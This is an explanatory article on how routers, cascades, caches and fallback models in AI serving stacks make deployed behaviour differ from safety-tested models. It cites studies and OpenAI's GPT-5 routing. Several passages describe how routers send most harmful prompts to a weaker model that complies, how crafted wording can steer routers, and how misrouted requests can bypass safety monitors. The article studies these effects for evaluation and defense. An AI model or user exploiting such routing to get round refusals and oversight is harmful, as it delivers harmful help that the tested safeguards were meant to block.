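# How caches, routers and fallback models change what a deployed AI model does

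## What stands between a model and its user

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a large set of numbers called weights and a procedure that uses them to continue a piece of text. Users don't access the weights directly. Their messages go to a company's servers and pass through several other programs before an answer comes back. The software and hardware between the weights and the answer make up the serving stack.

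Companies build serving stacks mostly for financial reasons. A large model costs money to run for every word it reads or writes, so a stack may send easy questions to a smaller model or reuse an earlier answer. It may also include filters against misuse and a spare model for busy hours. Any of these parts can change what a user receives, even when the model named on the product hasn't changed.

Safety testing mostly concerns the model. Before a release, the developer runs safety evaluations, which test what harm the model could help with and how it responds to harmful requests. The developer then reports the evaluations and the safeguards in a document called a system card. Readers of the card want to know how the product will behave, but its answers may come from somewhere other than the tested model. A substitute model has often been evaluated at its own launch, though the developer may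 not have tested when the switch happens or how the second model continues a conversation that the first one began.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer types into a printer company's help chat, "Can I return an opened ink cartridge?" The company rents its model from a developer. The company's software adds standing instructions and the conversation so far to the question, then sends the whole text (the prompt) to an endpoint, an address that accepts requests for a named model.

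A program called a gateway receives the request, checks which account sent it, counts it against a usage limit and keeps a log. If the model's provider is down, the gateway may try another provider.

The next component is a safety classifier, a separate automated system that flags requests or answers for blocking or rerouting. It is often a language model with its own serving stack. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one used in production to guard AI agents, which are programs in which a model acts through software tools. The classifier has 30 billion parameters (weights) and uses about 3 billion of them to process each token, a word or piece of a word. Its operators store the parameters at reduced precision so that it takes less compute to run. They also cap the length of text it reads, because every interaction has to wait for its result.

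The router picks which model answers. Some routers estimate how hard the question is, and others sort by topic. GPT-5, for instance, came with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A cascade instead tries a cheap model first and passes the request on if the answer looks inadequate. Routing can be used for safety as well as to save money. *False Floors* (2026) describes production routers that block or divert flagged requests and choose among proprietary and open models for the rest.

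Before any model runs, the stack may also check a cache for a stored answer to the question. If it finds one, it sends that answer to the user without running a model.

Otherwise, the request goes to a model server, a machine that holds the weights on specialized chips and produces the answer token by token. A popular model runs on many such machines, and a dispatcher spreads the requests among them. Finally, an output check screens the answer. When a product shows text as the model writes it, the customer may have read the first half of an answer by the time the check flags the second half.

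Real stacks rearrange these parts, repeat them or leave them out. The assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) has checks before the model plans, while it uses tools and after it writes its reply. If the planning step runs too long or produces an invalid tool call, the system falls back to a cautious reply based on the information it already has. It records the reason for each fallback and separates technical failures, such as timeouts, from policy failures, such as having no permitted action, because different teams have to fix them.

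### Three ways an answer can depart from what was tested

**Another model answers.** A router or a cascade may have chosen it, or it may be a fallback model, which answers when the requested model is blocked, over its usage limit or unavailable. Companies differ in what triggers the change. OpenAI switched GPT-5 users to smaller "mini" versions once they had reached a usage limit. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents a fallback service for developers in which only a safety classifier triggers the switch, and an overloaded model returns an error.

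According to the same documentation, a classifier can stop a model partway through its answer. What the fallback model receives then depends on how the developer's application displays text. If the application streams text as it appears, the fallback model receives the unfinished answer and continues from there, without the first model's private reasoning. If the application waits for complete answers, the fallback model starts afresh, without the unfinished text. The fallback model's own launch evaluations, in which it would normally answer from the beginning, provide little evidence of how well it finishes another model's half-written reply to a request that a classifier has just flagged, so the combination deserves separate attention.

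**The same model may be computed differently.** Operators often quantize a model, storing its numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. They also move it between types of chip or update the software that turns its probabilities into words. Most of these changes are meant to be harmless, but a mistake can be hard to see from outside because a slightly damaged model still writes fluent text. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to nominally the same model, each using its own hardware and software.

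**The user receives stored text or data that belongs to someone else.** A cache can return an answer written for another customer's question, and a storage fault in a chat product can show one person's conversation to another. These failures are closer to ordinary web bugs. Testing the model is almost no help in catching them, because the model may have done nothing wrong and may not have run at all.

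### Caches that reuse answers and caches that reuse computation

Two quite different things go by the name of cache, and only one of them replaces the model's answer.

A semantic cache returns a stored answer when a new question seems similar enough to an earlier one. Typically, a small model first converts the new question into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The cache then finds the stored question with the closest embedding. If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, the user gets the old answer. Otherwise, the request goes on to the main model, and the cache saves the new question and its answer.

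An hour before the customer asked about the opened cartridge, somebody else may have asked, "Can I return an ink cartridge if I have not opened it?" The two questions share nearly every word but may well have opposite answers. Matching two requests that need different answers is called a false hit. Raising the threshold makes false hits rarer, but it also sends more questions to the model, so the cache saves less. Requiring identical wording prevents this kind of error, but the cache can still return the wrong answer to a question like "Where is my order?", because the answer depends on who is asking.

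A prefix cache stores a model's intermediate computation for the opening text of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts with the same text. This works because, for each token, most current language models compute numbers that depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same first 2,000 tokens therefore share the numbers for those tokens, and the server needs to compute them only once. A company that starts half a million requests a day with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions can avoid reprocessing up to a billion tokens daily.

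With a prefix cache, the model still reads the rest of the prompt and writes a new answer, which should match the one it would have written without the cache, apart from small rounding differences. Any other change points to a bug. A semantic cache, by contrast, will produce some false hits even when it works as designed, because it has to guess whether two questions mean the same thing. A prefix cache does affect timing, which matters when strangers share one. A prompt whose opening is already stored gets a faster response, and the sender can measure the difference.

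### What a test result belongs to

An evaluation needs test questions and decisions about how to put them to the model and score the replies. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, counts all of this as the evaluation protocol. It advises testers to reproduce, as far as practical, the conditions in which people will use the model. The guidance covers automated tests, largely of capability, and leaves tests of safeguards and agents to other documents. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invites comments on a draft of its own, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge."

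A test result comes from one snapshot, a saved version of the model's weights, and developers save many snapshots during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model, reports results from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise. The exceptions include some of the most serious tests. Experts checking whether the model could help with biological weapons used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse, because refusals would have hidden its capabilities. Anthropic expected the final model to have broadly similar capabilities but did not compare the two directly. Versions can also change after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

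The software and settings used to run a model can also change its results greatly. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 89 command-line tasks. It succeeded in 71.9 percent of trials inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, and in 34.5 percent inside Grok Build, a rival program. A developer can also choose which setting to advertise. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch scores for GPT-6 Astra were "the maximum at any effort," effort being the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. Such a score can be accurate but describe a setting that few customers use. Developers also make mistakes when they run tests. Nineteen days after the release, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier run.

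The response a user gets can depend on the endpoint and even the account. OpenAI screens requests for cybersecurity risk and gives organizations enrolled in a special access program a more permissive route. Davidovich and colleagues had not enrolled. In their 801 trials of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the screen interrupted 43 and permanently ended 18 of them, and it sometimes stopped one attempt at a task while letting an identical attempt through. An enrolled tester would presumably have recorded a somewhat higher score for the same weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its consumer apps automatically passed requests flagged by a classifier to another model, while its developer interface refused them unless the developer had arranged a fallback.

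### Testing the model and testing the system

A bare-model evaluation tests the model without the routers, classifiers and caches that surround it in use. An end-to-end evaluation tests the whole deployed system by sending requests along the same route as a user's.

OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests to GPT-6 Astra without the surrounding safeguards to learn whether the model's own behavior was acceptable. A filter that caught every bad answer in testing would hide a badly behaved model until the filter failed. OpenAI also notes that its published jailbreak tests, which try to trick the model into giving harmful help, measure one of several layers of protection. For users under 18, however, it ran its tests with the special protections switched on.

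Developers tend to put more work into testing the bare model than the deployed product. In Anthropic's main behavioral audit of Mythos 5, other AI models tried to draw out bad conduct in about 2,900 investigations of the model alone. Anthropic acknowledged that these did not capture the public product's safeguards or its switching between models, and added a lighter set of about 440 investigations with both in place, all on misuse.

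Measurements on live traffic come closer still to what users experience. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, compared with 0.145 for its predecessor. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying ones. The two methods agreed in this case but could differ in others, because real users ask things that no test set contains.

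Testing each model separately and combining the results can misstate how often the whole system gives unsafe answers. Suppose model A gives an unsafe answer to 1 in 100 test requests and model B to 4 in 100, and a router sends a fifth of the traffic to B. The weighted average is 1.6 in 100, but this holds only if the requests that reach each model resemble the ones in its test. They usually won't, because the router sorts requests. If the dangerous ones happen to look easy, and B is the cheap model for easy questions, B will receive more than its share of them and the true rate will be higher. *RADE* (2026) likewise warns that a router can predict well, on average, which model people will prefer and still send the most serious cases to the cheaper model. It recommends drawing end-to-end tests from the traffic the system actually receives and deliberately adding hostile, unfamiliar and high-severity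 requests.

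## Research on routers and cascades that save money

Most published research on routing is about reducing bills. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the prices of 12 commercial models in March 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost 150 times as much per input token as GPT-J, a small open model. The paper estimated that a small business would pay about $21,000 a month to answer 360,000 customer questions with GPT-4. A cheaper model could answer many of those questions equally well. To identify them, a cascade runs the cheaper model first and checks its answer, while a router uses only the question.

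### How a cascade decides

The FrugalGPT cascade puts several models in order. The first model answers the question, and a small scoring model rates the answer between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the question goes to the next model:

return aᵢ if g(q, aᵢ) > τᵢ; otherwise call model i + 1

Here q is the question, aᵢ is the i-th model's answer, g is the scoring model and τᵢ is the threshold for the i-th model's answers. If the question reaches the last model, the user gets that model's answer whatever its quality.

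Chen and colleagues trained the scoring model on questions with known answers, so its score estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. A separate program then searched for the list of models and thresholds that gave the most correct answers within a budget. One of their datasets has 10,000 news headlines, and the task is to say what each implies about the price of gold. With a budget of a fifth of GPT-4's cost, the program put GPT-J first with a threshold of 0.96, then AI21's J1-Large with a threshold of 0.37, and then GPT-4 for the remaining headlines. This cascade was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 alone. It could beat GPT-4 because the models made different mistakes. On about 6 percent of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-J was right.

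With a smaller budget, the cascade matched GPT-4's accuracy on the headlines at 98.3 percent lower cost, which is the source of the paper's often-quoted claim of savings "up to 98%". It saved 73.3 percent on the legal task of deciding whether a sentence overrules an earlier case, and 59.2 percent on answering questions about a passage.

All three tasks have answers that a program can mark right or wrong, and each cascade handled only one kind of question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs labeled examples similar to the questions it will handle later. The operator of a general chatbot would struggle to collect them. The cascade also wastes money when its scoring model gives a good answer too low a score. In one of the paper's examples, all three models gave the same answer, but the cascade called all three because the earlier answers had scored too low.

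### How a router decides in advance

A router runs only one of the large models for each question, which saves time as well as money. Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid LLM*, trained a small language model to estimate whether a cheap model's answer would be about as good as an expensive one's. Their rule is:

use the small model if P(quality of small model's answer ≥ quality of large model's answer − t) > τ; otherwise use the large model

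The allowance t is how much worse the small model's answer may be than the large model's and still qualify. Without it, a much weaker model's answers would almost never qualify, and the router would have few examples of easy questions to learn from. The operator can change the threshold τ at any time without retraining the router, for instance to send more traffic to the small model during busy hours.

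In one test, the router sent 22 percent of questions to Llama-2 13B, a fairly small open model, instead of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and average quality fell by less than 1 percent. The gains were larger when the small model was closer in quality to the large one. At best, the router made 40 percent fewer calls to the large model with no drop in measured quality. Ding and colleagues measured quality with the BART score, an automatic rating from another language model. They chose it because it is cheap to run and tracks other measures of quality fairly well, but it is hard to tell how many bad answers a 1 percent drop represents.

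Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, used human preferences instead. Their main data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They started with 80,000 votes and, for some of their routers, added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost them around $700. Any two particular models had rarely met, so they grouped the models into ten tiers, treating the top two as strong and the third as weak. The router learned from the questions and the winners, without seeing the answers. Its rule is:

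use the strong model if P(strong model wins | q) ≥ α; otherwise use the weak model

Raising the threshold α sends more questions to the weak model and saves more money.

The best of the four routers on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, used matrix factorization, a technique from film and product recommendations. It chose between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, a cheaper open model. It sent 13.4 percent of the questions to GPT-4 and scored 8.8, closing half the gap between Mixtral's score and GPT-4's 9.3. A router choosing at random needed to send about 49 percent to GPT-4 to do the same.

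The paper's largest reported saving, a factor of 3.66, comes from the ratio of those two percentages. The saving is relative to random routing, although one of the paper's captions describes it as a saving over GPT-4. The paper estimates prices of $24.70 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $0.24 for the cheaper model. At those prices, using GPT-4 for everything would have cost about seven times as much as using the router, if answers were equally long.

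The savings over random routing were much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (a factor of 1.41), and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (1.49). When Ong and colleagues trained their four routers on Arena votes alone, all of them did worse than random routing on GSM8K. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2 percent of the training data, clearly improved results on other MMLU questions. Like the scoring model in a cascade, a router works best on questions that resemble its training data.

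Newer models have replaced the ones in these early studies, but researchers have kept refining the methods. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes BEST-Route, a system that can generate several answers with the small model and use another model to pick the best.

### A worked example

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per question and a strong model costs 20 cents. On a test of 1,000 questions, the cheap model gets 800 right and the strong model gets 950 right.

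In a cascade, the cheap model answers all 1,000 questions for $10. The scoring model accepts 700 answers, of which 680 are right. The other 300 questions go to the strong model, which gets 260 right for another $60. In total, the cascade gets 940 right.

A router might also send 300 questions to the strong model, but it has to choose them without seeing any answers, so it will probably choose less well. If the cheap model gets 640 of its 700 questions right and the strong model gets 270 of its 300, the total is 910. Sending 300 random questions to the strong model would cost the same and give about 845 correct answers.

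| Arrangement | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | $10 | 800 |
| Random choice | $67 | 845 |
| Router | $67 | 910 |
| Cascade | $70 | 940 |
| Strong model only | $200 | 950 |

The operator pays for both models on every question the cascade passes on. If the cheap model costs c, the strong model costs C and a share p of questions reaches the strong model, the average cost is c + pC. Leaving aside the cost of scoring, the cascade saves money only while p is below 1 − c/C. That limit is 95 percent here, where the strong model costs 20 times as much as the cheap one, but it would be 50 percent if the strong model cost only twice as much. For this reason, *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) warns that cascades suit tight budgets poorly when the small model often fails.

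### Router benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The early studies used different models and questions, which made their savings hard to compare. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) provided more than 405,000 recorded model outputs so that researchers could test routers on the same data. Two later benchmarks covered a wider range of questions.

In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-source routers and three commercial products on 8,400 questions from 23 datasets. The questions covered most of the subjects in the Dewey library classification. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 74.0 percent, and cost $14.02 per thousand questions. Microsoft's Azure router reached 68.1 percent for $0.54, so GPT-5 cost about 26 times as much for about six more percentage points. An open-source router called MIRT-BERT reached 66.9 percent for $0.15. On the hard questions, defined as those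 that at most four of 42 models answered correctly, GPT-5 got 27.5 percent right and most of the others got less than 10 percent.

Lu and colleagues count GPT-5 as a router because OpenAI sells it as a family of models with routing built in. They also list it as a single model with the same score, 74.04 percent, so it is unclear whether they tested the router that ChatGPT users have. Some other figures are uncertain too. For example, one table in the paper gives RouteLLM's accuracy as 47.0 percent and another gives it as 62.2 percent.

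Most routers in RouterArena cost about as much as using their own best model and were about as accurate. *LLMRank* (2025) explains that this can happen because many routers learn to send nearly everything to whichever model does best on average at a given price. Two open-source routers, CARROT and the vLLM Semantic Router, were exceptions, cutting costs by about 35 percent while losing less than 2 percent in accuracy.

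Routers in RouterArena draw on different models. RouteLLM had two to choose from, and the commercial service Not Diamond had 26, so a high score may reflect good models more than good routing. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by giving routers a common pool of models wherever possible. It collected 391,645 answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. It used 20 small models, with around 7 billion parameters each, to test whether routing could improve accuracy, and 13 large models of very different prices, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to test savings.

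The results support the basic idea of routing. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, cost about a nineteenth as much as GPT-5 across the tests but beat it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (53.8 percent to 47.9). The best routers exploited such differences to improve on GPT-5's average accuracy by up to 4 percent, or to match it for up to 31.7 percent less money. The strongest router overall, Avengers-Pro, sorts questions into 64 groups by similarity and involves no neural-network training.

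Many other routers did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. Li and colleagues used the FrugalGPT and Hybrid LLM methods to choose between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, and with both it was hard to save money without losing accuracy. The automatic router of OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, scored 24.7 percent below GPT-5 alone. It chose from its own pool of models, which the testers couldn't change but which included GPT-5.

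Routers seem to be better at identifying a question's subject than its difficulty. In the tests with small models, the leading methods did about as well as a simple rule that assigned each dataset to the model with the best average on it. They often failed when only a few models could answer correctly. On 410 questions that at most three of the 20 small models got right, two of the leading methods found a correct answer less than a quarter of the time.

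*HyDRA* (2026) describes a router of this kind that serves all users of GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. The router estimates how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use a request needs and picks the cheapest model that is good enough at all four. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it cut costs by 54.1 percent and came within 0.3 percentage points of the strongest model. On a multilingual test set, it cut costs by 37.5 percent and lost about three points.

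### What the studies count as quality

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, write the usual aim of routing as a formula. The designer looks for the router R that maximizes

λQ(R) − C(R)

where Q is the quality of the answers, C is their cost and λ sets how much quality is worth. The router can protect only what the designer includes in Q.

FrugalGPT measures quality by the share of correct answers, Hybrid LLM uses the BART score, and RouteLLM uses three tests of general ability. RouterArena adds response time and consistency when prompts are reworded. LLMRouterBench covers mathematics, code, logic, knowledge, emotion recognition, instruction following and tool use. None of the five measures refusals or harmful output. One of RouterArena's sample prompts is about deontological ethics, but it is a multiple-choice question with a correct answer. *Dynamic LLM Routers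 are Often Misguided* (2026) takes more care than most to compare routers fairly, generating every answer independently so that all routers face the same settings and prices, but it also defines a router's performance as accuracy and cost.

The omission matters because two models with similar accuracy scores can differ greatly in what they refuse. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 requests ask for help with a crime, and that the strong model in the worked example refuses them while the cheap one complies. If the test contains no such requests, the table will be the same whichever model handles them in deployment.

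Optimizing for correct answers could make refusals less common. Most of these tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a router trained on the results may learn to avoid models that refuse more often. In a cascade, the scoring model might treat a refusal as a failed answer and pass the request on, so a request that one model refuses could still be answered by a later one. FrugalGPT's tests don't measure whether this happens.

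Other researchers study routers meant to improve safety, but good test results may not carry over to real use there either. *False Floors* finds that evaluations of safety routing "break under distribution shift," as its full title puts it. They become unreliable when requests differ from the ones in the test.

### Where routers send simple and harmful requests

Most of this research focuses on accuracy and cost, but Kassem and colleagues examined how routers handle different kinds of prompts. They tested three of the RouteLLM routers and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. They gave the routers prompts from several categories and recorded how many went to the stronger model in each pair. Many of the coding and mathematics problems were deliberately easy enough for the weaker model to handle. The 50 harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection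 used to test whether models refuse such requests.

| Router | Simple coding problems sent to the stronger model | Harmful prompts sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 100% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 100% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, Llama 3 classifier | 92% | 48% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 69.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 10% |
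| Random choice | 57% | 50% |

The open-source routers sent almost every coding problem to the expensive model, even the easy ones, which wastes money but does little other harm. They had apparently learned to treat all code as hard, which fits the finding in LLMRouterBench that routers mostly sort by subject.

The results for harmful prompts are more worrying. In this part of the study, the matrix-factorization router chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small open model. When the harmful prompts were put plainly, GPT-4o refused all of them and Mistral-7B complied with all of them. A system that sends 96 percent of such prompts to Mistral-7B will therefore comply with about 96 percent of them, which an evaluation of GPT-4o alone would not show.

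Kassem and colleagues give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. They first look up the training examples most similar to each harmful prompt, and report that 45 of the 48 prompts sent to Mistral-7B closely resembled training examples. They suggest a possible "backdoor," a term that usually means a flaw somebody planted. Later they write that the training data similar to AdvBench mostly favors the strong model, which should have had the opposite effect.

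A simpler cause may be RouteLLM's training data, which includes votes on which answer people preferred. Someone who asks for something harmful may well vote for a weaker model that helped over a stronger one that refused. Training on such votes would lead the router to send more questions of that kind to the weaker model, even if nobody had tampered with the data. Kassem and colleagues did not test this explanation, but developers could do so by checking how people voted when a model refused.

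Fifty prompts are a small sample, and Mistral-7B is an extreme case because it refused nothing. The Amazon figures are weaker evidence than the others because they show only where the prompts went, and the cheaper Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, may have refused many of them. The 69.3 percent for the Meta router can't be a share of 50 prompts tested once, so it's unclear how many trials it is based on. Still, the routers differed enough to justify testing each one on harmful requests before using it. The study also found no worrying pattern with 200 prompts containing personal information, which the router divided fairly evenly between the two models.

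Small adjustments to a router can also have large effects. When Kassem and colleagues raised one router's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of mathematics questions going to GPT-4o fell from 100 percent to zero, and questions from other categories also moved to the weaker model. An operator who changes the threshold to save money may send a whole category of requests to a different model, and would then need to repeat any safety test done at the old setting.

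A router's choice can depend on a prompt's wording as well as its subject. When Kassem and colleagues added mathematical or coding keywords to prompts on other subjects, the router switched to the stronger model in 98 percent of cases on average. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 420 RouterArena questions and found that many routers, including commercial ones, often picked a different model afterward. They asked for extreme rewrites, some with so many typing errors that the meaning was barely recoverable, so ordinary rephrasing would presumably change the choice less often. Still, somebody who asks the same question twice in different words may get answers from two models, and a safety test that uses only one wording can miss the second model.

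### Deliberate misrouting

If accidental changes in wording can alter the choice of model, a user may be able to alter it on purpose. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate security problem in *Rerouting LLM Routers*. The control plane is their term for the part of a system that decides how to use one or more models. A system has control plane integrity if this part keeps working properly when someone writes a request to interfere with it. A system can lack it even if every model in the system is hard to misuse, because the attack targets the router.

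Researchers have attacked a variety of open-source and commercial routers, causing them to send requests to the stronger model. The attacks worked whether or not the attackers knew how the router worked, and they did not lower the quality of the answers. The immediate damage is financial, because a company that relies on its router to keep most traffic on a cheap model could end up paying for the expensive one.

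These results have limited bearing on safety because the attacks send requests to the stronger model, which is often the better guarded one. An attack that sent a harmful request to a model less likely to refuse it would be more dangerous, but these results don't establish that such an attack would work. The results for ordinary harmful prompts also suggest that, with some routers, an attacker would need little effort to reach such a model.

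*RerouteGuard* (2026) covers both attack and defense, and presents a detector for manipulated requests. Any such detector will flag some ordinary requests by mistake. If it flagged 1 percent of them, a service with a million ordinary requests a day would wrongly flag 10,000. If the system then blocks those requests or sends them to a different model, the detector also changes what ordinary users receive.

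## OpenAI's routing in ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Since then, the company has automatically switched users between models to give harder questions more reasoning, to enforce usage limits, to handle emotional conversations and to keep advanced hacking skills from people it hadn't vetted. It has stopped some of this switching.

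### The GPT-5 router

GPT-5 was a single name for several models. The two main ones were gpt-5-main, a fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model that succeeded o3. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. Each main model had its own mini version as a fallback.

According to OpenAI, the router chose between the two main models based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this." OpenAI kept training the router after launch on signals such as when people switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct.

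The academic routers described earlier learn from a fixed set of examples. A router that keeps learning from its users can improve between model releases, but it can also change the share of requests that each model receives. Results from a safety test of the whole system in August might not hold in October, even if OpenAI had changed neither model.

None of the training signals that OpenAI lists measures harm, although the list may be incomplete. Some of them could reduce safety. For example, if one model refuses a harmful request and the user switches to another that complies, a router trained on that switch could learn to send similar requests straight to the second model. OpenAI doesn't say in the system card whether it filters out such cases.

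Developers who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API) chose a reasoning model themselves, without the router. Researchers who tested GPT-5 through the API therefore tested only one component of ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI tested before launch

The main text of the *GPT-5 System Card* focuses on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. An appendix gives the results of standard safety tests for gpt-5-main-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano, an even smaller model for developers. The tests cover forbidden requests, known jailbreaks and harmful combinations of text and images. The main text also includes some results for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which show how much an answer could depend on which model gave it.

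| Test | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, difficult medical conversations (score) | 46.2% | 40.3% | 25.5% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions: right answers | 55% | 22% | 46% |
| SimpleQA: wrong answers | 40% | 26% | 47% |
| Safe responses to difficult prompts about biological weapons | 92.1% | 93.6% | not given |

On difficult medical conversations, the reasoning model scored almost twice as high as the fast one. If the router had split these conversations evenly and at random between them, the average score would have been about 36 percent. The real average depended on how well the router recognized difficult medical questions, which OpenAI did not report.

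The mini model did better than the full one in some tests. It answered fewer SimpleQA questions correctly, but it apparently left about half of the questions unanswered, so it also gave fewer wrong answers. It was also slightly safer on the biological weapons prompts. In tests of attacking simulated computer networks, gpt-5-thinking completed none of the five scenarios without hints, while gpt-5-thinking-mini completed one of them in two of 30 attempts. OpenAI judged that neither model posed a high cybersecurity risk. Still, these results are a reason to test fallback models separately rather than assume that a smaller model is less capable of harm.

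The choice of model could also affect which safeguards applied. As a precaution, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It ran two automated monitors on all traffic to that model and its mini version, one to detect content about biology and one to check whether an answer was safe to show. The system card made no similar commitment for gpt-5-main, presumably because OpenAI considered the fast model too weak to need the monitors. If they did not run on gpt-5-main, a biology question that the router misclassified as easy would also have bypassed them.

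The card contains no measurements of the router, such as how often it chose each model, how often it chose badly or how safe the combined answers were. OpenAI did test other parts of the assembled product. Outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours on the models and safeguards, and some worked inside ChatGPT. Two groups spent two weeks looking for ways to hide malicious instructions in the outside services that ChatGPT connects to. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI changed some safeguards before the launch. OpenAI also writes that it tested the system "end-to-end directly in the final product," but the results it gives from its testing campaigns are about gpt-5-thinking or specific safeguards.

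### Switching models in sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing. When a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional topic, ChatGPT could pass a message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. It did this even when the user had chosen GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept in ChatGPT until February 2026.

Users noticed that some GPT-4o answers had changed, and many objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) republished on September 28. Turley acknowledged "strong reactions" and said the system chose a model for each message separately, so a switch was temporary. He compared the switching to routing hard questions to reasoning models, and said the aim was to give answers that follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

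The comparison is only partly convincing, because the ordinary router chose a model for people who had left the choice to OpenAI, whereas the safety router could override a user's choice. Someone in a crisis may not be able to judge which model would respond best, which is a reasonable argument for overriding their choice but not a strong one for hiding the switch.

Turley wrote that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked," so users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask about it. Because ChatGPT routes each message separately, the answer may also be ambiguous. A person might receive a reply from the safety model and then ask which model is active. That question isn't emotional, so the router could send it to the usual model. Turley did not explain whether ChatGPT would then name the model answering now or the one that wrote the earlier reply. Labeling each message with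 the model that wrote it would have avoided the problem.

### What the October 2025 addendum measured

On October 3, OpenAI also deployed a new version of GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model that most ChatGPT users received, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, compares the new version's test results with those of the August 15 version.

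| Test | Acceptable answers, August 15 version | Acceptable answers, October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Users who express an intent to harm themselves | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The new version scored better in 12 of the 13 categories, and its score in the other, extremism, fell by less than one point. It also resisted known jailbreaks somewhat better. It was slightly worse on factual questions, answering 52 percent of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, up from 49 percent.

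The rate of unacceptable answers fell by about 90 percent on the test for delusions and 95 percent on the test for emotional reliance. These figures probably exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's summary of the update gives a smaller reduction of 65 to 80 percent in answers that fell short of what it wanted.

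These results cover only the two versions of the default model. They don't show how often the safety router detected a person in distress or rerouted someone who wasn't. The tables also leave out GPT-4o and the reasoning models, so readers can't compare the model a user had chosen with the one that replaced it.

A simple calculation shows why the missing figures matter. If the default model fails on a share f of sensitive messages, the safety model fails on a share g, and the router catches a share d, the combined failure rate is

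(1 − d)f + dg

if the router is equally likely to catch the messages on which the default model fails. The August version failed 72.7 percent of the delusion tests. Suppose that the safety model would have failed 7.4 percent, like the October version. A router that caught 80 percent of the messages would bring the combined rate down to about 20 percent, and one that caught half would bring it down to about 40 percent. Replacing the default model with the October version brings it to 7.4 percent even if the router catches nothing. Improving the default model was therefore the more dependable remedy, though it did nothing for people who continued to use GPT-4o.

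### The retreat from automatic reasoning

OpenAI wrote in the original system card that it planned to combine the fast model and the reasoning model "in the near future." GPT-5.1 took a partial step by letting its Instant model decide whether to reason before answering, while a separate option called Auto still chose between models. The two mechanisms were easy to confuse, and Willison wrote in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* that he had been unsure whether OpenAI was dropping the router.

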